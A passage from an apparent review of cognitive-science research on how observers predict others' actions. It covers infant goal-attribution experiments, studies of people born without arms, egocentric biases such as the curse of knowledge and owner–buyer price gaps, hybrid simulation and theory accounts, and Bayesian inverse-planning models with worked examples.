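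An observer who relies on learned links also can't distinguish a goal from a side effect. Running makes people sweat, but someone running towards a bus stop probably wants to catch the bus. Teleological reasoning can rule out sweating as the goal, because there are easier ways to sweat. It can also reveal goals the observer has never thought of. Csibra and Gergely imagine a friend who keeps pouring hot coffee back and forth between two cups, washing the empty one each time. An observer who simulates the friend may find no reason why they themselves would do this, but one who looks for a result that would justify the effort may realise that the friend is cooling the coffee.

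Csibra and Gergely think that people use all three mechanisms, and that a learned link can supply a quick guess for the slower ones to check. This seems more plausible than the view that people use only one. The route of the neighbour who always walks to the depot by the road is hard to predict from either efficiency or simulation, but an observer who has seen the neighbour take it every Friday could predict it from a learned link.

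### Snaking arms and a raised knee

If infants understand actions by copying them, they should have trouble with an action that no human arm can perform. Csibra describes a test of this in infants aged six to eight months that he published with Victoria Southgate and Mark Johnson in 2008. The infants first watched a hand reach behind an obstacle, grasp a ball and bring it back. The researchers then added a second obstacle that blocked an ordinary reach. In one video, the hand pushed the second obstacle away and then took the ball as before. In the other, the arm bent around both obstacles in an S shape and took the ball in a single step.

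Infants' looking times suggested that they found the impossible, snaking reach more consistent with what they had seen before than the possible reach, which involved pushing. Infants who had first seen the hand make an inefficient reach showed no such difference, so it is unlikely that the first group simply found the pushing more interesting. They seem to have known too little about arms to rule out the snaking reach, and to have judged it by the number of steps it saved.

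This is strong evidence against motor simulation, because infants cannot have rehearsed a movement their arms could not make. But the kind of planner that could handle the jumping circle would also choose the snaking reach if it had no information about elbows.

In 2007, Marcel Brass, Gergely and two colleagues scanned adults' brains while the adults watched someone operate a light switch with their knee. The action was reasonable when the person's hands were full, but odd when their hands were free. Areas that researchers associate with reasoning about other people's minds, including part of the superior temporal sulcus, were more active when the action was odd. Mirror areas showed no such difference.

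The result makes sense if copying the movement does not tell the observer why someone would use a knee, since the movement is much the same in either case. But the lack of a difference doesn't show that the mirror areas contribute nothing, because they could have been equally active in both cases. The extra activity elsewhere might reflect observers looking for a reason that made the knee efficient, or asking themselves what would make them use their own knee. The second would be simulation of a decision, which doesn't require copying the movement.

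### People born without arms

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people who could not make normal arm movements because they were born with absent or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, and despite some variation between individuals, they perceived, anticipated and understood arm actions as efficiently as other people did. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, unless that would put the arm in an awkward posture. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign of motor simulation, but the five participants showed it too.

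In one experiment, participants watched progressively longer clips of an actress miming an action, such as playing the guitar, until they recognised it. All five did as well as the controls. Another experiment showed the actor only as 12 moving dots marking the head and main joints. Relative to the controls, three of the five had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions, while the other two did not. The researchers originally took those two as proof that vision alone is enough even under extreme conditions.

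Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds about the dots. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) added three participants and compared all eight with 27 controls. The eight still recognised the mimed actions normally, needing less than a second of film on average, like the controls. With the dots, however, they did worse than the controls on arm actions.

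| Median number recognised, out of 20 | Arm actions | Leg actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 controls | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant, who had no legs either, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. When the researchers showed the same arm actions as ordinary films, the participants recognised nearly all of them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that motor simulation is unnecessary when people can see a familiar action clearly, but can help when an action is hard to make out, perhaps because covertly copying the movements keeps them in memory for longer.

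Small samples make the earlier findings less secure. The main test the researchers used to compare one person with a control group would detect a deficit of two standard deviations only about 60% of the time. One of the original five people also had working hands attached close to the shoulders, so could presumably have copied finger movements. *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, a 2020 study of people born with one hand, also criticises the small samples and reports that its participants were worse than others at telling whether a pictured hand was left or right. The pictures showed postures that are difficult to learn about just by watching.

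People born without arms might also have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. A study of people with lifelong facial paralysis, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, acknowledges the same possibility. Its findings show that someone can recognise expressions efficiently without copying them, but other people might still recognise them by copying. Compensation is a harder explanation to apply to J.R., a patient who lost his motor abilities as an adult. Over three years, a disease damaged the motor and premotor areas of his brain and made it increasingly difficult for him to produce actions, yet he continued to recognise them as quickly and accurately as controls.

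Most of these tests concern recognition, which is easier than prediction when the whole action is visible. But the 2016 experiments included anticipation, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) reported in *Typical predictive eye movements during action observation without effector-specific motor simulation* that people without the relevant limbs also look ahead normally as an action unfolds. Together with J.R.'s case, these findings make it very unlikely that people need to copy familiar movements to understand them or predict where they are going.

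### Sticky mittens

Experience of an action may still matter more to infants, who are learning what actions are for. Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys, and then swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the original toy, which suggests they had linked the hand to its goal. They showed no such difference when the back of the hand dropped onto the toy. Woodward concluded that infants first attribute goals only to familiar human actions, such as grasping.

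Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, suspected that the infants had seen no point in the unfamiliar action. When they repeated the experiment with the back of the hand moving the toy to a new place, six-month-olds attributed a goal to the hand. Infants did not attribute a goal to a mechanical claw that moved a toy. According to Biro and colleagues, infants of this age could attribute a goal even to a wooden rod if it moved by itself, had a noticeable effect on the toy and varied its approach. Infants have no experience of acting as a rod, so they must be able to learn what an action is for by watching its effects.

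Younger infants offer a more direct test, because researchers can give them an ability they don't yet have. Three-month-olds cannot reliably grasp things, so in 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave some of them mittens covered in Velcro, which stuck to toys when the infants swiped at them. Infants paid attention to which toy another person wanted if they had used the mittens before watching that person reach, but not if they watched first. Infants who had touched the toys more while looking at them also tended to be more sensitive to the other person's goal.

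The mittens might have given infants a motor routine with which to simulate the other person's reach, or might have taught them that hands can get hold of toys. Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke investigated this in 2013 using barriers. Three-month-olds practised with sticky mittens on a surface with nothing in the way, then watched someone reach over a barrier for an object. These infants looked longer when the person made a needlessly indirect reach. Infants whose mittens had not let them pick anything up did not distinguish direct reaches from indirect ones.

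This practice could not have taught the infants to adjust a reach to a barrier, because they had never encountered one. Skerry and colleagues suggest that infants already expected efficient action and needed the mittens only to discover what the person was trying to do. This is a good explanation, but a simulation theorist can argue instead that practice might have given infants a new action for their planner to use, and that a planner that avoids wasted effort would adjust this action to a barrier the first time.

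Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke (2019) gave infants no practice. In five experiments, a total of 152 three-month-olds watched people reach for objects efficiently or inefficiently. When the person just picked the object up, the infants showed no clear preference. When the person's touch changed the object's state, the infants looked longer at the inefficient reaches. This difference disappeared if a short gap in space and time separated the reach from its effect, as we would expect if infants cared about what the hand caused.

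A visible effect could therefore substitute for a session with mittens. That favours the view that experience supplies knowledge of outcomes, because watching an object change gives an infant no practice at reaching, but it doesn't prove that the mittens work this way. In 2014 Sarah Gerson and Woodward found that using sticky mittens had a benefit for infants that only watching someone else use them did not. Acting might teach infants more because they can feel when they touch the toy and can tell that they caused it to move, but it might also supply a motor routine.

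Neither possibility implies that observers always need personal experience of an action. Infants may need it to learn about an action whose purpose is hard to see, but not one whose effect is obvious. Experience could also improve their estimates of effort, just as the observer with the bad knee learned about hills by climbing them. An infant who has never lifted anything may not know that going around a heavy toy can take less effort than moving it.

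### Deciding without moving

The evidence against motor simulation is good but, as with the jumping circle, it doesn't count against off-line simulation of decisions. Someone born without arms still has preferences and chooses between plans. They could pretend to want the guitar on the far side of the room, consider that a person with arms can pick it up, and use their own decision process to predict what that person will do. They would need to know what arms can do, but not how to move one. Similarly, a passenger who has never driven can predict that the driver will overtake a slow lorry by considering what they would want in the driver's place.

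Three-month-olds are a harder case because nobody knows how much they can plan. Their failure to grasp toys may only reflect poor control of their hands. The mitten studies test whether infants have carried out an action, but don't show whether they could plan one. Similarly, J.R. had lost the ability to produce a movement but still had some way of deciding between actions.

To test whether observers use their own decision process, researchers need to change how observers choose rather than which limbs they can move. The experiment with attractive and poor gambles did this for adults.

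## Hybrid accounts and egocentric errors, 2003–2018

### Knowing too much

Some of the mistakes people make about one another are hard to explain if they predict from a theory. Adults know that people are usually unaware of things they had no chance to see or hear about. If observers applied this rule, their predictions would depend only on what the target had seen or heard about, but they are also influenced by what the observers have since learned themselves. Economists named this problem the curse of knowledge in the 1980s.

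An experiment in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) adapted the story of Maxi's chocolate for adults. A girl puts her violin in one of several containers and goes out, and her sister moves it. Participants estimated how likely the girl was to look in each container on her return. Those who were told the violin's new location gave the original container a lower probability than those who were told only that the sister had moved it, as long as the new container seemed a plausible place for the girl to look. Knowing where an object really is may also explain some of young children's difficulty with false beliefs. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues report in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* that younger children pass as often as older ones when they don't have to set aside their own knowledge.

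### What a mug is worth to someone else

People's feelings can also distort their predictions. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave university mugs to a random half of a class. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept, buyers stated the highest they would pay, and each side then estimated the other's average. The experimenter drew a price at random and carried out the sales, so nobody could gain by misstating their price.

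| Average price | 61 students | 43 students |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' lowest price | $5.40 | $6.37 |
| Buyers' estimate of it | $4.06 | $4.39 |
| Buyers' highest price | $1.56 | $1.85 |
| Owners' estimate of it | $2.93 | $3.93 |

Owners and buyers both knew that owners would want more than buyers would pay, but in the first study each group underestimated the gap, expecting about $2.50 when it was $3.84. Some of the students in this study had recently attended a lecture on the endowment effect that described almost the same experiment. A theory-theorist would expect learning about the effect to improve people's predictions, but these students' estimates were no better than the others'. The researchers did not check what the students remembered from the lecture, so this is only weak evidence against theory-theory.

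This error can cost people money. In a third study, students acted as agents who each had $10 to buy a mug for someone else. They could make only one offer, and they kept the change if the owner accepted. They offered $4.92 on average, while owners wanted $6.83 and accepted 19% of the offers. The agents earned an average of 75 cents, but would have averaged $2.15 by offering $6.50. When Van Boven and colleagues repeated the exercise, people whose deals had failed blamed the other side's greed more than the effect of ownership.

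In the last study all 54 participants were agents, and 29 of them first received a mug to keep. These mug owners offered $6.24 for someone else's mug, while the other agents offered $5.36. The mug owners also thought they would have asked a higher price as sellers ($5.91 against $5.06), and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in offers. The result fits simulation theory, because owning a mug changed the agents' feelings and also their behaviour towards owners. But owning a mug may also have taught them something about owners that they could add to a theory. When the researchers asked directly what price the owner would want, the two groups did not differ reliably ($5.35 and $4.90).

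*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) later divided such predictions into two judgements. Observers first predict how they would feel in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. On this view, buyers misjudge owners largely because they mispredict how they would feel if they owned the item.

Some of the error may not be egocentric. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, found that people generally overestimate how much others will pay. This could explain why owners overestimated what buyers would pay, but not why buyers underestimated what owners would accept.

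### Stopping too soon

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose that people start from their own view and adjust away from it in small steps, checking after each step whether the estimate is plausible for the other person and stopping as soon as it is. Their estimate therefore lands at the edge of the plausible range closest to their own view. Suppose two people both think that anywhere between 40% and 70% of an audience understood a joke. The one who found it obvious starts at 100% and stops at 70%, while the one who missed it starts at zero and stops at 40%.

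People's eye movements are consistent with their starting from their own perspective. In an earlier experiment by Keysar and others, one person told another which objects to move around an array of boxes, some of which only the listener could see into. Most listeners looked first at objects that the speaker could not see, and some reached for them, before finding the one the speaker meant.

If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should make more egocentric errors. Epley and colleagues had 96 students read about a man, Tom, and then listen to a message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one message, Tom says that the friend will have to see a comedian to believe how hilarious he is. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, but the friend did not know Tom's opinion. The students judged whether the friend would hear the message as sarcastic.

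| Messages that students expected the friend to hear as sarcastic | Tom had a bad experience | Tom had a good experience |
|---|---|---|
| Students with three seconds to answer | 66% | 28% |
| Students with no time limit | 50% | 45% |

The hurried students also took longer to say the friend would hear the message differently from them (1,013 milliseconds) than to say he would hear it the same way (820 milliseconds). Those who took their time showed no reliable egocentric bias, so people can sometimes correct for what they know.

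In another experiment, the chance to win a prize made estimates more accurate. Participants tasted two colas after learning which was Coke and which was Pepsi, then estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told which was which. The true figure was about 50%. Participants guessed 64.8% on average with no prize on offer, and 54.4% when the most accurate guess could win a $50 gift certificate.

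Van Boven and colleagues had also offered some of their owners and buyers $2 for an accurate estimate. The average error was $1.87 with the reward and $2.28 without it. This difference is not reliable, but 43 students were too few to rule out a modest benefit. The tasks also differ, because a cola drinker knows that the other tasters lack only the labels, while a buyer who tries harder still doesn't know what it is like to own the mug.

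### A leak, a default or a piece of evidence

In his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, Goldman attributes egocentric errors to observers' failure to quarantine their own mental states. If some of these states enter the simulation, they move the simulated decision towards the one the observers would make for themselves.

A patient known as WBA, who had frontal brain damage, showed something like this in an extreme form. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, compares him with PF, a patient with damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. In one test, a neighbour watches through a window as someone hides a passport in a pizza box. The person then swaps the passport for scissors while the neighbour is away. Both patients knew the box held scissors, but when asked what the returning neighbour thinks is in it, WBA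 nearly always said scissors, while PF mostly said pizza.

WBA's answers look like leakage of his own knowledge, since he had no difficulty attributing a false belief when he did not know the truth himself. But he also failed tests of self-control that did not involve other people's minds, and observers may need self-control even if they predict from a theory.

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, explain how an observer can make an egocentric error without simulating anything. Suppose an observer wants to predict what a colleague will conclude on hearing that the US president has died. Even with an excellent theory of how people draw conclusions, the observer's prediction depends on whether the colleague knows who the vice president is. Nobody can check all the beliefs that might matter, so it is practical to assume by default that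 other people share one's own beliefs. An observer who forgets to correct one of these assumptions when it is wrong will make an egocentric error.

A third group of explanations treats the observer's own reaction as evidence about other people. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that it is reasonable to learn from a sample of one, even if the one is oneself. Suppose an observer initially regards every possible share of walkers who prefer the hill, from none to all, as equally likely. After *n* walkers, of whom *k* took the hill, the best estimate of the share is:

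(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

An observer who has seen nobody else and would take the hill should therefore estimate 2/3, and one who would take the road should estimate 1/3. They disagree because they have different evidence, and neither has made a mistake.

Under the same formula, an observer's own choice should matter little once they have seen many other people choose. If both observers then see 20 strangers take the road, the first should estimate that 2/23 of walkers, or about 9%, prefer the hill, and the second 1/23, or about 4%. In 1994 Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found that people kept projecting their own answers even after learning that 20 randomly chosen others had all answered alike. People also gave their own answer more weight than another person's. So at least some projection goes beyond what the evidence justifies.

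The curse of knowledge is even harder to explain this way. Knowing where the violin is now gives the observer no evidence about what a girl who was out of the room believes. Leakage or an uncorrected default explains the error better. With the mugs, a buyer who doesn't care for mugs can reasonably expect owners to ask a low price, and buyers who valued the mug less did expect lower prices. But individual tastes should roughly cancel out across a class, so the average error must come from something else. People might underestimate the effect of ownership because they can't imagine it or because they have no law about it.

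### Learning what someone else likes

Observers often predict the same person many times, which lets researchers model how their predictions change. Tor Tarantola and colleagues did this in "Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning" (2017). Participants learned another person's preferences from feedback, and their own preferences affected how accurately and quickly they answered. The best explanation was that participants used their own preferences as a starting estimate, which mattered less as feedback accumulated, but that their preferences also continued to influence each choice of answer.

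The evidence account predicts the first part, but the second looks more like unintended carryover. Both also appeared when participants learned something that did not concern another person, so neither was specific to predicting people. The egocentric influence could also improve performance when participants had little other information, as Dawes's argument implies.

A 2012 study by Shinsuke Suzuki and colleagues, "Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions", used brain scans as well. In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two symbols and learned from the results how often each one paid. In the other, they predicted another player's choice between two symbols and then saw both the choice and its result. The model that best explained their predictions used two kinds of error to update an estimate of what the other player expected from a symbol. In simplified form:

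new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (payoff − old estimate) + *b* × (1 − predicted probability of the choice)

Suppose the observer's estimate for a symbol is 0.5, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1. The observer gave the other player only a 30% chance of choosing this symbol, but the player chooses it and receives a reward of 1. The reward adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the estimate and the surprising choice adds 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the new estimate is 0.67.

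The first error is the kind observers would learn from when playing the game themselves. It correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the lower middle of the front of the brain, where Suzuki and colleagues also found the corresponding signal when participants played for themselves. The second error correlated with activity in other prefrontal areas. Observers could learn from it only by watching how this particular player behaved, so even on the researchers' own interpretation, simulation alone was not enough for learning to predict the player's choices.

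### What shared brain activity can prove

Two conditions that Saxe set in 2009, before Suzuki's study appeared, can be used to judge whether the shared signal shows that observers reuse their own decision process. The same mechanism must be active when people are in a mental state and when they attribute that state to someone else, and its output must be the basis of the attribution.

Many studies fail the first condition because they compare the wrong things. Simulation theory requires an overlap between, for example, being lazy and judging that someone else is lazy. Some researchers have taken it as support for simulation that a region in the medial prefrontal cortex becomes active both when people judge whether they are lazy and when they judge whether a friend is, but this is an overlap between two judgments. Suzuki's study avoids this problem because its participants made real choices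 in one of the games.

Other evidence meets the first condition but not the second. People with damage to the amygdala, a brain structure that helps to detect threats, show fewer physical signs of fear and are also poor at recognising fear in faces. Goldman takes cases like this as evidence for a basic form of simulation, in which people recognise an emotion by partly undergoing it. But one patient, SM, recognised fear normally once researchers told her to look at the eyes. Patients with such damage can also recognise fear from posture and know what kinds of situation frighten people, so they can attribute fear without the amygdala.

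The shared signal in the prefrontal cortex doesn't clearly meet the second condition either, because a scan shows which areas are active during a prediction but not which of them produce it. The overlap also leaves some doubt about the first condition, because each point in a scan covers many neurons. One group could process the observer's own rewards while a neighbouring group processes other people's. The observer would then have two matching mechanisms, like the mind Heal imagined, rather than a single mechanism used for both.

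### Dividing the work

By the end of the 1990s, few people in the debate thought that observers use only one process. In a 1997 paper, Stich and Nichols suggested that people might simulate how a new belief changes a target's other beliefs and then use a theory to predict what the target will decide. They also pointed out that people sometimes literally put themselves in the target's situation, for example by doing a sum to predict someone else's answer. They said that if all of this counts as simulation, nobody can sensibly deny that simulation occurs, and the useful question is which process people use for which predictions.

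Heal's answer was that people simulate only rational steps between thoughts, as she had explained in response to the errors with lottery tickets and mugs. Because people have to think quickly and take short cuts, she counted a step as rational if others could see some sense in it, even if it did not meet the standards of logic or statistics.

Stich and Nichols object that this standard is loose enough to cover whatever people predict well. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two men who arrive at an airport half an hour late for their flights. One flight left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone (96%) said that the second man would be more upset, and they are presumably right. But both men missed their flights and neither could have done anything about it, so it is hard to see why the second man's reaction is any more rational than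 an owner's attachment to a mug. Unless Heal can say in advance which steps make sense, her restriction amounts to the claim that people can simulate what they can predict.

They suggest keeping the restriction and dropping the word "rational". Perhaps only some of the mechanisms that produce people's beliefs and decisions run on pretend inputs, and researchers would have to find out which. This avoids the vagueness, but the proposal yields no predictions until they do.

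Nichols and Stich made more definite proposals in their 2003 book *Mindreading*. They treat accuracy as a sign of simulation. People are remarkably good at predicting what others will infer from new information, and a theory that could do this would have to contain much of the psychology of reasoning, so it is simpler to suppose that people use their own reasoning. They take systematic mistakes, such as those about mugs, as a sign that people are relying on incomplete knowledge instead. They therefore propose that observers simulate the target's inferences but rely on stored information to work out what the target wants. Observers then use their own planning to find the best way for the target to get it, which is the calculation that the rationality principle describes.

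Accuracy is not a very reliable sign of simulation, because theories can be accurate too. People also do not always predict other people's inferences accurately. They wrongly expect others to give up a belief when the evidence for it is discredited, which is one reason Saxe rejected this division of labour.

Goldman's 2006 account gives simulation a larger role than Nichols and Stich's does. Observers can use theory to help choose which beliefs and desires to pretend to have, but their own mental processes then produce a decision from them. Goldman must therefore attribute errors that Nichols and Stich would blame on a faulty theory to wrong inputs, or to observers' failure to quarantine their own beliefs and desires from the simulation.

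Perner began as an opponent of simulation theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view he defended with Kühberger in a 2005 chapter as a hybrid version of it. Their earlier experiments, which compared observers who saw one condition with observers who saw both, had already suggested that people use a mixture of processes. A hybrid account based on this test can identify the process behind each kind of prediction without relying on how accurate the predictions are, but only after someone has run the test.

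### Reasons instead of pretence

Perner later defended an account that does not rely on simulation. In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) argue that observers look for the reasons a situation gives the target to act. If a friend is hungry and the cafeteria has food, these facts are reasons for the friend to go there. Observers weigh these reasons much as they would their own, and expect the friend to do what there is good reason to do.

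This resembles simulation because the observer thinks about what would be worth doing. But the observer doesn't pretend to be hungry, make a pretend decision or identify a mental state by introspection. The friend's hunger is a fact that anyone can take into account. If the friend has just had a knee operation and can't walk, the observer will no longer expect the friend to go, and may see the same facts as a reason to fetch the food for the friend. In the parcel case, the observer would notice that the hill is the easier route for someone with sound knees, even if the observer's own knees are bad.

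Perner and colleagues call this teleology. In Csibra and Gergely's account, observers need only judge whether an action is an efficient way to reach a goal, but Perner and colleagues add that the goal must be worth reaching. This requirement reflects part of how people explain actions, but it makes the infant experiments harder to understand, because it is not obvious why a small circle would benefit from touching a large one.

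Perner and colleagues' account is much closer to Heal's early proposal, in which observers predict a friend's answer to a sum by doing the sum themselves. If simulation means only using one's own decision process for a second purpose, weighing reasons on a friend's behalf may well count as simulation. Perner and colleagues have shown how observers could predict actions without pretence, but they have not shown that observers use a different mechanism.

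Maxi will look for his chocolate in the box because he falsely believes it is there. He has no good reason to look there, because the chocolate is in the cupboard. To explain how older children and adults predict his action, Perner and colleagues propose that they keep a record of what Maxi has seen and reason counterfactually from it, concluding that if the chocolate were still in the box, he would have good reason to look there. Perner and colleagues call this teleology-in-perspective. Their account implies that children cannot predict actions based on false beliefs until they can reason about how things would be if the facts were different.

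They offer three pieces of evidence. In 2013, Priewasser, Roessler and Perner ran a game in which three children raced to fill a stack with beads, which they could take from a common supply or from each other. Taking a rival's beads makes sense only to a child who understands that players want incompatible things. Children who passed a false-belief test took rivals' beads two and a half times as often as those who failed. In another experiment, a hungry puppet asked for a *heku*, a word the children had never heard. Only those who passed a false-belief test tended to give it an apple rather than an unfamiliar object that it couldn't eat. But many abilities, including self-control, improve at about age four, and either result might reflect one of those.

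In the third experiment, children hear a story in which a mother puts sweets on a high shelf that her son can reach but her small daughter can't. The son takes them to his room. Asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds wrongly say in her room. In a later version by Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner, the mother sees the boy stooping and mistakes him for his sister. Asked where the mother thinks the sweets are, children make the same error, although they have been passing ordinary false-belief tests for years.

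Perner and colleagues argue that children who simulated the mother would answer correctly. She put the sweets out of the girl's reach and thinks the girl came, so she must think the sweets are still on the shelf. But Goldman's account can explain the mistake. The children know that the sweets have left the shelf, and if this knowledge affects their simulation of the mother, who thinks the girl came, they would naturally answer that the sweets are in the girl's room. To separate the two accounts, researchers could check whether children make fewer mistakes when they don't know what happened to the sweets.

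Perner has also looked for the two parts of his account in the brain. Schurz and Perner (2015), in *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, used nine theories to predict which brain areas people use in six kinds of task, and compared the predictions with pooled results from many scanning studies. On Perner's account, teleology should involve the posterior superior temporal sulcus, and taking another perspective should involve the inferior parietal lobule. As predicted, the first area was active for animated shapes, rational actions and false beliefs, but not for judgements of personality. The second was active only for false beliefs and personality judgements. Perner's account did better than most of the others, but it made no clear prediction for several combinations of task and area. The results also can't show whether people who think about a rational action are weighing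 reasons, simulating or applying a theory.

### What each account rules out

A hybrid account that lets observers use either the rationality principle or mental simulation for any prediction can explain every result. Hybrid accounts are therefore worth testing only where they rule out some possible results.

| Account | What observers do with their own thinking | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
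| Heal | Simulate rational steps | Good simulation of a step that her standard had already classed as irrational |
| Nichols and Stich (2003) | Simulate inference, and plan for the target | Regular errors about inferences when observers know the target's beliefs |
| Goldman (2006) | Simulate decisions as well as inference | People who decide abnormally but predict normal decisions as well as others do |
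| Perner and Kühberger (2005) | Simulate in some cases | Different answers from different tests of the same kind of prediction |
| Perner and colleagues (2018) | Weigh the target's reasons without pretending | Children who understand false beliefs before they can reason counterfactually |

Nichols and Stich's account is the most vulnerable to existing evidence. The mistake about bogus evidence already counts against it, unless observers had failed to imagine how the participants felt. The experiment with attractive and poor gambles is also hard to reconcile with it. A run of good gambles changed what observers expected an average person to accept, which should not happen if observers use stored information to predict what people want.

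That experiment fits Goldman's account better, but not completely, because the observers' own valuation did not affect their predictions about someone who likes risk. He can reply that they used a theory to predict that person, but to keep this from being ad hoc, he would need a rule for when observers stop using themselves as a model. Epley and colleagues suggest that people rely less on their own view when the target belongs to a very different group or is someone whose views they already know well. Observers might see a person who likes risk as belonging to a very different group, but those who enjoy gambling might see a person who hates risk the same way.

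Stich and Nichols had proposed a more direct test in 1997. If people use a theory to predict decisions, brain damage could leave someone unable to make sensible choices but still able to predict other people's. If people simulate instead, damage that impairs their own decision-making should distort their predictions in the same way. A patient who chose recklessly and expected everyone else to do the same would be good evidence for Goldman's simulation account, provided that the patient still knew what other people wanted and believed.

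## Inverse planning as a mathematical form of the rationality principle, 2009–2026

An observer can use Csibra and Gergely's rationality principle to predict an action, but not to decide how confident to be in that prediction. Someone who takes a slightly indirect route may have a different goal or may just be careless, and the principle gives no way to weigh these possibilities. Inverse planning models weigh them with probabilities, inferring an agent's goals or beliefs by working out which would make the observed actions good plans. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to a common view of vision, on which the visual system works backwards from an image to the scene that produced it.

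### From goals to actions and back

The model starts with a planner that computes the value of each available action for each possible goal. Baker and colleagues describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision problem, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, and the effects and cost of each action. In their mazes, a step up, down or sideways costs 1 and a diagonal step costs about 1.41, in proportion to the distance. Standing still also costs 1, so an agent with a goal has a reason to keep moving. The value of an action is the negative of the total cost the agent can expect if it starts with that action.

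A softmax choice rule turns these values into probabilities:

P(action | goal) = exp(*β* × value of the action) / sum of exp(*β* × value) over all available actions

The number *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost never makes a mistake. Suppose two routes lead to a goal, one of 4 steps and one of 6, so their values are −4 and −6. The agent takes the shorter route with probability 0.88 if *β* is 1, and 0.73 if *β* is 0.5. Only the difference between the values matters, so the rule gives the same probabilities for routes of 104 and 106 steps, although a real person might not notice which of those was shorter.

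To infer the goal, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions seen) ∝ P(actions seen | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing anything. To predict the next action, the observer averages over the goals, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

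P(next action | actions seen) = sum over goals of P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions seen)

In a hypothetical example, a circular path ten steps long passes a walker's front gate. The bakery is four steps to the left of the gate and the post office four steps to the right, so the walker can also reach either by going six steps the other way. The observer considers the two goals equally likely and sets *β* to 1.

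The walker turns left. Someone going to the bakery would do this with probability 0.88, and someone going to the post office with probability 0.12. Since the two goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the walker is going to the bakery rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

The bakery is now three steps ahead. Turning back would make the trip five steps, one back to the gate and four from there to the bakery, so a walker going to the bakery carries on with probability 0.881. The post office is five steps away in either direction, so a walker going there carries on with probability 0.5. The observer should therefore expect the walker to carry on with probability 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.5, or about 0.84. With *β* at 0.5 throughout, this probability is about 0.67.

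If the walker carries on, the probability that the bakery is the goal rises to 0.93. If the walker turns back, it falls only to 0.64, because the model treats the change of direction as a slip. Most people would suspect that the walker had changed their mind or forgotten something, but this simple version of the model cannot represent either possibility.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues therefore compared several assumptions that an observer might make about goals. Sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the middle of the maze was solid in some trials and had a gap in others. When the alien went round a wall with a gap, people gave a lower rating to a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. The same path did not lower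 that goal's rating when the wall was solid.

In a second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people predicted a path the alien had not yet taken. The table gives the correlations between people's average answers and four models, after a correction for overfitting.

| Assumption in the model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
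|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb in the bottom row ignores everything before the latest step, yet it did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. Most paths pointed clearly to one goal, so all the models made similar predictions. Their predictions differed mainly when the latest steps led equally towards two goals. In those cases, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other if the alien had gone round the wall earlier, whereas the rule of thumb gave both goals about the same probability.

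The third experiment is the most relevant to prediction. People saw up to four bent paths that an alien had taken to the same goal, then judged whether it would go straight to the goal from a new starting point or pass through the place where the earlier paths had bent. They expected the direct path if a wall explained the bend. Otherwise, they expected the alien to pass through the same place again, especially if the detour was long and the alien had made it from several directions.

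This explains when an observer should suppose that a wasteful action has a hidden purpose, a question the infant experiments left open. A hidden stop can explain any detour, but the prior makes complicated goals less probable than simple ones, so the observer should infer a stop only when the movements would be too improbable without one.

However, no single assumption about goals did best in all three experiments, and the best value of *β* ranged from 0.5 to 5. A model with this much freedom might fit any judgements people made. Baker and colleagues reply that people choose the assumption that best explains the movements they see. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also gave the aliens' movements the highest probability. This is a good reply, but the comparison covers only four models and the groups were small.

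Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had used this kind of model in an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, to predict what an agent will do when the constraints on it change. Infants had to make this kind of prediction when the rectangle disappeared from the path of the jumping circle.

### The truck behind the building

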